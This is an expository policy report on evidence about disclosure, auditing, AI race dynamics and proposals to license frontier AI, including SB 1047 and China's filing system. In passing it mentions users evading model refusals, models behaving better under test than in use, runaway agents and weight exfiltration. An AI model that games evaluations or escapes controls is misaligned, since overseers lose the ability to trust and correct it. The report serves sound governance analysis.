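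Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. This estimate is less certain than the fall in violations because it also depends on how much an inspection improves compliance and how many neighbouring workplaces one counts. Johnson's estimate in a 2017 draft was "at least 40". It counted only about 20 later inspections in each neighbourhood, and Johnson called it a likely underestimate.

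The result doesn't support replacing inspection with publicity, because each press release announced violations that an inspector had already found and penalised. Only about 1% of inspections led to penalties above the cutoff, so OSHA had to carry out roughly 100 inspections to find one case that qualified for a press release. If every such case led to a release, and each release deterred as much as 210 inspections, then 100 inspections with publicity would deter as much as 310 without it. This is a rough calculation, since a tenth press release in the same town would presumably achieve less than the first. But it shows that publicity multiplied the effect of an existing inspectorate. A company's announcement about itself is different because no official has checked it or attached a penalty.

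The improvement also depended on union strength. Within ten kilometres, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection where unions were strong, and had no effect where they were weak. Johnson attributes this to employers' fear of demands from their workers. Frontier AI researchers rarely belong to unions, but they are scarce and can move to a rival, so they might have similar leverage if they learned of a violation.

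### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to undergo yearly audits by private firms. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment. Of 473 plants, 240 continued as before, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. The other 233 got the new system:

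1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant had no hold over the auditor's income.
3. A separate team went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accurate reports, as 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds and reviews evaluations, explains.

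The old audit system had been badly corrupted. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), a news article on the experiment, reported that 59% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while ordinary audits cited only 7% for it. Auditors had tended to report readings just below the limit. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%. The state used the more accurate readings to enforce its laws, which gave the plants a reason to pollute less, and they did. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator began requiring that auditors be assigned at random.

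The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the repeat measurements or the bonus. An AI audit law that adopted only one of these changes might achieve much less. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that auditors tend to say what a company wants when that company picks and pays them.

Extra inspections did less than better audits. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes another Gujarat experiment, which doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more. When the regulator chose for itself, it visited half of all plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times, so the extra visits were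 going to plants with less pollution to find. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random, though this figure comes from a simulation, not the experiment. There are so few frontier AI companies that an inspectorate would have no trouble choosing among them, but it would find it harder to choose which models and internal uses to examine.

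### When disclosure is worth requiring

The mixed record fits the account that Fung, Graham and Weil give in *Full Disclosure*. They argue that disclosure works when the new facts become part of routines that people already have. A grade on a restaurant door reaches customers as they decide where to eat, whereas a government report that they would have to look up mostly does not. They recommend disclosure only under certain conditions:

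- A lack of information contributes substantially to the problem.
- People can agree on how to measure it.
- Someone can communicate the results in a usable form.
- The users have the will and the ability to act on them.
- The organisations that disclose are able to improve.
- Society can accept uneven results.

Water reports met most of these conditions. The surgeons' report cards fell short on measurement because no adjustment fully captured how ill a patient was. The measurement problem is worse for catastrophic risk from AI, which has no agreed measure. AI risk also fails the last condition, because if four developers respond to a disclosure law and a fifth does not, the fifth can still cause a disaster for everybody.

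In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reject mandated disclosure almost entirely. They argue that mandates work only if legislators choose the right facts, companies present them well, and people read, understand and use them. People face far too many disclosures to read, and would usually rather have advice than data. Shorter forms don't solve this, because the choices themselves are complicated. They add that legislators like disclosure because it looks cheap and offends few people, so it can take the place of more effective rules.

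Massachusetts water suppliers improved their conduct even though few customers are likely to have studied the reports closely, which is hard to reconcile with this view. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also draw their examples mainly from loans, medical consent and privacy notices, where ordinary people make unfamiliar decisions. Their criticism is weaker for a technical report to a regulator, and the breach-notice estimates likewise suggest that telling a regulator does more than telling customers. The worry that disclosure will displace stronger rules does apply to frontier AI, but none of these experiments tested that political claim.

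### From frequent harms to rare ones

Researchers in these field studies could count injuries, violations and hospital admissions. Even so, a trial with more than 13,000 workplaces could not quite establish that inspections prevent injuries. Catastrophic harm from AI, by contrast, is hopefully very rare, and only a handful of frontier companies could cause it.

Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that a new rule would halve it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level of significance, a study would need roughly

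7.84 × (0.01 + 0.005) ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

developer-years with the rule and as many without it. (The 7.84 follows from the 80% and the 5%.) With five developers in each group, that would take about 940 years. The groups would not be independent either, because each developer would watch what happened to the others.

Counts of smaller failures may be a poor substitute for counts of disasters, because the two may have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for a sign that its refineries were safe from fires and explosions. Measures that prevent slips and falls do little to stop a tower from overfilling with fuel. Similarly, a developer could receive fewer complaints about its chatbot while its protection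 against theft or a runaway agent got worse.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI policy should also draw on simulations, adversarial tests and historical cases, because the science of evaluating AI is too immature for policymakers to rely on the kind of trials that medicine prefers. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, look to nuclear power, where insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge operators by how they manage risk, without waiting for accidents. A weakness of this approach is that companies and officials can follow formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts, as research cited in the paper found in Japan before the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

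The Gujarat audit result probably applies best to frontier AI, because it concerns whether auditors tell the truth, which researchers can check without waiting for a disaster. A second team could rerun a sample of a developer's safety tests on the same model, as Gujarat's team repeated the pollution readings. However, a soot reading measures the pollution itself, while an AI safety test can miss the danger even when its results are reported accurately.

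## Whether rivals should see each other's progress: models of an AI race

When an AI developer discloses its progress, the information reaches its competitors as well as regulators and the public, and those competitors may respond by hurrying. Researchers have studied this reaction mainly with game theory, which works out what self-interested rivals would do under stated assumptions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) complicates the case for transparency because, in its model, teams that know more about each other's abilities, and about their own, can end up taking greater risks.

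### How the race works

Several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

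A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, *µ*, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If *µ* is large, the gaps in skill between teams are usually too wide for a team to close by skipping precautions.

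Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. They do this under three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's capability.

### A race between two teams

Take two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 0.8.

**No information.** Both teams are in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth 0.2*s*, so the gain is 0.8*s* × *d*. The cost is that its system is riskier by *d* in the half of races it would have won anyway, or 0.5 × *d*. Cutting corners stops paying when the two are equal:

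0.8*s* = 0.5, so *s* = 1/(2*e*) = 0.625.

The risk of disaster is 1 − 0.625, or 37.5%.

With **private information**, the same reasoning leads a team with capability *c* to choose *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*) = *c*/1.8. Stronger teams are more cautious because they expect to win. The stronger team always wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 0.667/1.8 = 0.37 and the risk is 63%.

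**Public information.** The leader now chooses the highest safety level that the other team will not find worth undercutting. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4. To overtake it, the laggard must accept a safety level just below *s* − 0.4, which is also what winning would then be worth. Conceding is worth 0.2*s*. The laggard is indifferent when

*s* − 0.4 = 0.2*s*, so *s* = 0.5.

In general, the leader chooses *s* = lead/*e*, capped at 1. The lead between two random teams averages 1/3, so without the cap the average safety would be 0.333/0.8 = 0.417. The cap applies in only 4% of races and lowers the average to 0.413, so the risk is about 58.7%.

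The general formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the same three figures. Ignorance is by far the safest condition, but it requires teams not to know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this roughly described the situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers now run their models on many of the same tests, so the practical choice is between private and public information, and public information is slightly safer in this example.

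### What the ranking depends on

The order of the last two conditions changes with the numbers. These risks come from the same formulas, for two teams:

| Maximum capability *µ* | Enmity *e* | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 37.5% | 63.0% | 58.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0% | 27.0% | 34.7% |

With *e* = 0.8, public information is more dangerous than private information once *µ* passes about 1.54. Under private information, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, which quickly becomes rare as *µ* rises. Under public information, two strong teams also take large risks if they are closely matched, which remains fairly common.

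Adding teams raises the risk in most cases. With five teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 0.8, the risk is between 75% and 80% in every condition, so what the teams know hardly affects it.

These percentages are not estimates of the danger from real AI, because they follow from assumptions that are easy to question: the team with the best score always wins, only the winner can cause a disaster, each team chooses once, and no agreement or regulator restrains anyone.

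### When the leader can still lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the first of those assumptions. Research involves luck, so in their model a team with score *k*<sub>1</sub> beats one with score *k*<sub>2</sub> with probability

exp(*m* *k*<sub>1</sub>) / [exp(*m* *k*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(*m* *k*<sub>2</sub>)].

The parameter *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A team whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 99% if it is 50. Teams mostly don't cut corners when *m* is low, because they gain little by doing so.

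Publishing capabilities then has two opposing effects. Some rivals discover they are far apart and compete less, while others discover they are close and drop their precautions to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In their main illustration, with *µ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is the more dangerous condition only when *m* is above about 6. Even then, it may add little risk. As *m* grows without limit, their model becomes the 2013 one, whose formulas give a risk of about 49.5% under both conditions at those settings.

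They expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and they put speed first. If AI follows this pattern, publishing capabilities could help early in the race and do harm near the end.

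Secrecy can also make a race worse by letting rivals wrongly believe they are behind. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of its long-range missiles without proving that it had them. The US Air Force believed the boasts, and America built missiles quickly. In 1961 America learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. But the American arsenal grew to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after the mistake was known, so ignorance can't have been the only cause. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate their model, and the cases don't test it.

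They also let the loser's precautions affect the overall risk. This suits frontier AI better, because a company in second place can lose control of an agent during a test. Every team then takes less care, because it gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues say the same work finds that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. News of a large lead might therefore calm one competitor but make another desperate.

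### Methods, goals, capabilities and code

These models treat information as a single quantity, capability, which every team either sees or doesn't. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) distinguishes several kinds of openness.

He considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, provided it doesn't give away much else. Outsiders can find mistakes that a developer would like to overlook, and developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, which get tested all the time. Openness about goals and governance is also generally good, because a team that trusts its rival's intentions has less to fear from losing (a lower *e* in the 2013 model).

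Openness about capabilities has mixed effects. It helps governments and the public to prepare, but it may intensify the race.

Openness about scientific methods and source code carries the greatest danger. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be close to the front. A leader that needs six more months to make a finished system controllable can take them if it is a year ahead, but if it is only a month ahead, it has to choose between safety and first place. When the lead is small, safety measures that make a system slower are just as hard to adopt. But Bostrom adds that openness long before the critical stage may do little harm, since the ideas would have spread by then anyway, and that shared code makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI.

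Bostrom's categories assume that a developer can reveal one thing without revealing the rest, which is difficult with software. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could do nothing with the chatbot unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. A developer also can't take back a file or stop recipients from passing it on.

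A developer can avoid this by keeping the model on its own computers and letting people use it through an online interface. The developer can then check who users are, monitor what they do and remove any capability that proves dangerous. Shevlane suggests that outside researchers could study a model's inner workings in the same way, without receiving a copy. A government, rather than the company, could set the terms of access.

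Withholding a model works only while others can't reproduce it. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, with the more capable versions last. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* describes the attempts to copy it in the meantime, including one by an undergraduate. Frontier models now cost far too much for a student to reproduce, but a rival company could. Structured access protects a model's method much better than it hides its capabilities, because competitors can see what the model can do through the interface.

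### Why a slowdown needs visibility

Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements. Their model does not include agreements, so their percentages do not reflect this drawback. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants developers to slow down together, as some of their leaders proposed in September 2026.

Suppose two developers agree to pause. If one cheats, it gains 1 unit of advantage a month until the other notices, then loses 6 units when the agreement collapses. The cheater ends up 3 units worse off if it is caught after three months, but 3 units better off if it is caught after nine. The figures are invented, but they show why the speed of detection matters as much as the penalty.

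Recent theory supports letting rivals see each other's progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a delay before rivals can observe what a firm has developed internally, as is the case with AI companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, but each would presumably want proof that the others had stopped. In *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, which makes the pact self-enforcing. A disclosure rule alone doesn't compensate the laggard in this way.

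Human behaviour provides some evidence too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' general appetite for risk did not significantly predict their unsafe choices once researchers accounted for position in the race and earlier moves. It recommends better transparency, monitoring or credible commitments. However, learning that it is behind gives a player a new reason to take risks, so transparency without commitment could increase unsafe behaviour.

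The boldest case for visibility comes from AI 2040, a 2026 scenario with policy proposals attached. Its main plan is an agreement between the United States and China to limit the pace of AI development, and neither government would have to take the other's word. Each would therefore need to see how the other's data centres were using their computing power. The plan recommends going much further, to "total research transparency":

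1. Companies may train and experiment with models only in designated research data centres. Other centres may only run approved models.
2. American and Chinese auditors, with monitoring devices, make sure that companies log everything they do in the research centres.
3. Model weights and some training data stay in a sealed database that no person can read directly.
4. Anyone may request the rest, including code, algorithms and experimental results, and whatever leaves the centre also goes into a public record.
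5. A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data makes it hard to smuggle out the weights.

At that speed, copying out a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days, so the limit slows the theft, but someone still has to detect it from the public record.

The plan's main reason for such openness is that governments and companies would make better decisions, partly because officials would no longer depend on experts employed by the companies they regulate. The second is that companies and governments would find it much harder to abuse their power, for example by secretly training a model to serve their own interests. Other benefits listed in the plan are that many more people could look for cheating, and that a company would have little reason to pursue a dangerous new method for competitive advantage if its rivals could copy it at once. One drawback noted in the plan is that companies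 might avoid safety research that could embarrass them. Another is leaks: the plan's very rough guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would reach outsiders. The estimate falls to 47% if researchers and auditors worked inside a secure area and released only edited reports, and to 14% if they could not leave or communicate at all.

By the plan's own account, these more secretive arrangements would also let the two governments verify the agreement. Its argument for inspecting computing power is therefore much stronger than its argument for publishing algorithms, which rests on a judgement that bad regulation is more dangerous than secret projects. If the agreement collapsed, the algorithms would remain public and many developers would be closely matched in a race with no limits, which is the situation Bostrom warned against. Inspecting computing power raises the trade-off between proof and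 secrecy that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Auditors can ease this trade-off by checking only narrow facts, such as whether a large training run is under way.

### What rivals should see

The models and arguments support different rules for different kinds of information.

| Information | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and lessons from failures | Everyone, apart from details that would help an attacker | Makes every team safer at little competitive cost |
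| Goals, governance and commitments | Everyone | Reduces the fear of a rival's success |
| Use of computing power | Inspectors, and the other parties to any agreement to slow down | Lets each side detect cheating early |
| Capabilities of unreleased models | An authority that can act, and those who must prepare defences | Gives warning without starting a contest over rankings |
| Algorithms and training code | Outside reviewers under controlled access, unless enforceable limits on development exist | Publication tightens the race and is irreversible |
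| Model weights | Nobody outside the developer's secure systems | A copy escapes every later restriction |

The rule for unreleased capabilities is the least certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues would favour publication if luck still decides much of the race, and nobody has measured whether it does. Secrecy about capabilities is also hard to maintain, because staff change jobs and companies advertise their progress to investors. If rivals will hear rumours anyway, an accurate public figure may be less dangerous than an exaggerated one, as the missile race suggests. Confidential reporting is the more cautious choice because an authority can publish a report later but can't withdraw it once rivals have read it.

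## Calls to license frontier AI and the objections, 2023 to 2024

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people began asking who should decide whether the next model was safe. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should regulate his industry. He called for safety standards, independent audits and a new agency to license the development of advanced systems, according to Stanford HAI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, said at the same hearing that the country needed something like the FDA to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale releases.

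In 2023, senators proposed two licensing schemes, neither of which Congress passed. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced general-purpose models. Applicants would have had to test their models, manage risks, report incidents and accept audits. Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have licensed only dominant platforms, defined by their number of users and sales. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT, so a company can deploy a transformative model without being dominant.

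### The argument for licences

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the most detailed case. Its 24 contributors, not all of whom endorsed every claim, included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that three difficulties set frontier models apart from other software.

Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do, which "Frontier AI Regulation" calls the unexpected capabilities problem. Earlier language models gained some skills quite suddenly as they grew, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, though other researchers dispute how sudden these jumps were. Users found further abilities after release, for example by telling a model to reason step by step or giving it a search engine.

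The deployment safety problem is that developers can't reliably stop a released model from doing harm. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding wording that gets around the refusals. Developers also have to guard against abilities they don't know about.

Capable models also spread quickly, which the paper calls the proliferation problem. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Rivals can reproduce a model, often within one or two years, and thieves can steal one before its release.

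A developer might release a dangerous model without knowing it, fail to prevent its misuse, and have no way to recall the copies. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation had to begin during development. Rules for particular sectors, such as hospitals or banks, would miss criminals and hostile governments.

"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) proposed that developers assess each model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, match the terms of release to the risk, and reassess the model as new information came in. A regulator would be able to demand information, inspect sites, and publicly name and fine offenders. The paper considered licences justified only for the most dangerous activities and said that requiring them for the models of 2023 might be excessive.

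### How approval would work

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes licences for three stages of the work: running a large data centre, training a model in it, and releasing the model. Combined with the proposals of Anderljung and colleagues, the process would run roughly like this:

1. A developer plans a training run above a compute threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10<sup>26</sup> operations, perhaps more than anyone had used by 2023.
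2. Before training, the developer shows that it can protect the weights from theft and files a risk assessment. The data centre needs its own licence.
3. The developer tests the model during and after training, and files the results with its plans for preventing misuse.
4. The regulator reviews the evidence and then approves the release, refuses it or attaches conditions, such as limiting who may use the model.
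5. After release, the developer monitors use and reports problems. The regulator can change the conditions or withdraw the licence.

Updates complicate the last step, because a developer may change a model many times a year. The FDA has begun to address this for AI medical devices by letting manufacturers describe a limited set of future changes in their first application. Guha and colleagues doubt this method would suit general-purpose models.

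### Drugs and aeroplanes

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine the comparison with drugs and define approval regulation as compulsory testing with a veto. Each part strengthens the other, since a company that needs approval will test more. Drug companies also make most of their money from new products, so they want to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge the next one. Frontier developers rely similarly on new models, so they would probably have the same incentive.

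Other parts of the comparison fail. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, which may make it riskier than the version the regulator approved. Drug regulators know many of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and can measure how often they occur. Nobody has an equivalent list of harms for frontier AI, and a model may behave better in a test than in use. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with bank stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A drug that fails review also does no harm in storage, but someone could steal a model that failed and run it.

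Approval also requires extensive monitoring. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and AI developers face no comparable oversight. Even the FDA struggles to ensure that companies keep studying drugs already on sale. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Carpenter and Ezell still leave open the possibility of approval for AI, since data centres could report very large training runs and a small number of big developers would be easier to supervise.

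Aircraft certification is a second template. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves a design with a type certificate, then issues a production certificate that lets the manufacturer build copies. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests that this scheme could be useful for AI. A regulator could certify one version of a model as it certifies an aircraft design, but the production certificate would add little, because copies of a file are identical. The harder problem is that nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour as well as engineers can predict a wing's, which they can check by bending the wing until it breaks and comparing the result with their calculations.

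Anderljung and colleagues draw a better comparison with experimental aircraft, which need special permission even for test flights because a test flight can kill people. By the same reasoning, an AI licence might have to cover internal tests as well as release.

### Do falling costs defeat a threshold?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an early case against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They noted that training Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023, took only 384 chips running for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the rental prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, this would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. They estimated less than $1 million because bulk buyers pay less. They argued that when training is this cheap, too many people can afford it for anyone to police.

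They also cite image recognition, where the cost of training to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. At that rate, the cost of a model would fall from $100 million today to $1 million in eight and a half years. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given standard of language model was halving about every eight months. At that faster rate, the same fall in cost would take about four and a half years. These estimates fit their conclusion that licensing could gain "a few years" at most.

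Events have strengthened the objection to fixed thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1 in January 2025 that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests of mathematics and coding. It was built on DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each fragment of text and learned from 14.8 trillion fragments. Training takes about six operations per parameter per fragment, so the total was

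6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations,

about one-thirtieth of the proposed threshold. The extra training that produced R1 added comparatively little.

But the most capable models have remained very expensive, so regulators can still use a threshold to identify the leading developers. A delay of a few years is also useful if governments and companies use it to fix vulnerable software or tighten controls on the sale of dangerous materials.

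### Incumbents, expertise and open models

A licence could protect the companies that already have one. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market was $1.141 billion, which few newcomers can pay. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the campaign for licences as regulatory capture. They also warned that if thousands of applications relied on the same few models, one security flaw could expose them all, and that a handful of companies could influence what millions of people think.

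The charge of regulatory capture looks weaker than it did in 2023. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, which is hard to explain if licensing would have benefited his company, though he may have come to expect a less friendly regulator. Frontier AI also became concentrated in a few companies without licensing, mainly because computing power costs so much.

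The danger to small companies depends on the licensing threshold. If compliance cost $5 million, it would add 5% to the cost of a $100 million model but double the cost of a $5 million one. Regulators who lower the threshold to keep up with cheaper training would therefore entrench incumbents more. Careful drafting alone can't resolve both objections, because keeping up with cheaper training requires a low threshold and protecting small companies requires a high one.

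Governments also lacked people who could judge a license application. Stanford HAI reported in 2023 that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs took government jobs. Smith adds that a regulator would need its own computing power and the ability to act very quickly. This objection has weakened since Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and hired researchers from leading AI companies. The institute and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. But both institutes relied on the developers' cooperation, and neither could block a release.

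Licensing would be hardest on open models, whose developers publish the weights. A licence that required developers to monitor or withdraw every copy would amount to a ban on open models. Guha and colleagues warn that such a licence could make flaws harder to find, since outsiders have long helped to discover security problems in open software. Anderljung and colleagues agree that open models are valuable, but would have developers hold back potentially dangerous ones until there was a safe way to release them.

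Since 2025 Chinese companies have published many of the strongest open models, and an American licence could not have stopped them. This strengthens the argument that one country cannot enforce such a rule alone. It also supports the 2023 warning about proliferation, so it is a better reason for international agreement than for doing nothing.

### Licensing compared with milder rules

Guha and colleagues compared licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing, and found serious difficulties with all four.

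| Approach | What it requires | Technical difficulty | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers inform the public | Some of the information may be impossible to collect | Agencies need experts to check it |
| Registration | Developers inform the government | The criteria may not match the risk | There may be too many models, and developers may evade the rule |
| Licensing | Developers need approval first | It is hard to set standards for a model with no fixed use | Agencies must review, monitor and revoke, and incumbents may benefit |
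| Auditing | An auditor checks compliance | Experts may not agree on what to measure | Auditors must stay independent, and audits are expensive |

The policy brief from Stanford HAI recommends starting with reports of harmful incidents and with private auditors supervised by the government, as auditors of public companies are. Officials would learn what goes wrong without inspecting every model themselves. The brief also favors giving existing agencies more authority rather than creating a new one, which would have to share its work with regulators of medicine, finance and transport.

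This order is sensible for a government that knows little about the technology. But incidents are reported only after they happen, so the approach works well if early failures are small and instructive, and badly if the first serious one is a catastrophe.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits both approaches. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence to export his encryption program. A federal court accepted that his source code was speech, but the Supreme Court never ruled on the question. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but probably not model weights, which are instructions to a machine.

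If a court treated a model as speech, requiring a licence to release it would be a *prior restraint*, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Courts accept some licensing of this kind if the law sets clear standards, the agency decides promptly, the applicant can go to court and the government has to justify a refusal. A regulator that needs months to test a model might find it difficult to decide promptly.

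A court's decision would also depend heavily on what the tests look for. Courts are fairly lenient towards rules that ignore what a speaker is saying, but much stricter towards rules that target particular content, such as instructions for a biological weapon. The government would have to show that a rule of the second kind serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. Mark and Scher think it could succeed. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving even peaceful training to terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack. Mark and Scher expect judges to find the danger of biological weapons more convincing than the danger of losing control over an AI system.

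A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

Disclosure laws raise a different problem, *compelled speech*, because they force a company to say something. In 1985 the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to give factual and uncontroversial information, provided the requirement was reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are less tolerant when a law demands opinions. In September 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A law requiring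 AI companies to publish the results of a specified safety test would therefore probably be easier to defend in court than one requiring them to say how likely a model is to cause a disaster. Licensing faces greater legal risk than disclosure, though a carefully written licensing statute could probably survive a court challenge.

### China's filing system

China has required official clearance for many public AI services since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect. The rules cover services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots. The provider assesses its own service and files the results with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can test the service and ask for changes before the national office adds it to a public list. The procedure is called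 a filing but works much like a licence, because a company must complete it before offering the service to the public. By the end of 2024 the regulator had listed 302 services.

A technical standard issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The provider must ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

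A model could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That failure rate may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate text but would be far too high for instructions to make a weapon. The standard mentions deception, self-replication and biological weapons as concerns but sets no comparable tests for them. It exempts purely internal use.

The Chinese system is good evidence that a government can review hundreds of AI services without stopping its companies from competing. It provides only weak evidence about preventing catastrophes, because it mostly screens for other things. It also confirms many licensing opponents' fear that a government with a veto will use that power to control political speech. Mark and Scher cite DeepSeek's R1, which asks users to change the subject when they bring up the Tiananmen Square protests.

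### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, a bill that stopped short of licensing but went well beyond disclosure. Its final version covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train, along with some costly modifications of them. It was concerned with "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers had several duties:

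- **Before training**, they had to protect the model against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut down promptly. The shutdown had to stop the training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that others had downloaded.
- **Before release**, they had to test whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, take reasonable care to prevent it, and withhold the model if the risk remained unreasonable.
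- **Each year from 2026**, they had to hire an independent auditor.
- **After a safety incident**, they had 72 hours to tell the state's Attorney General.

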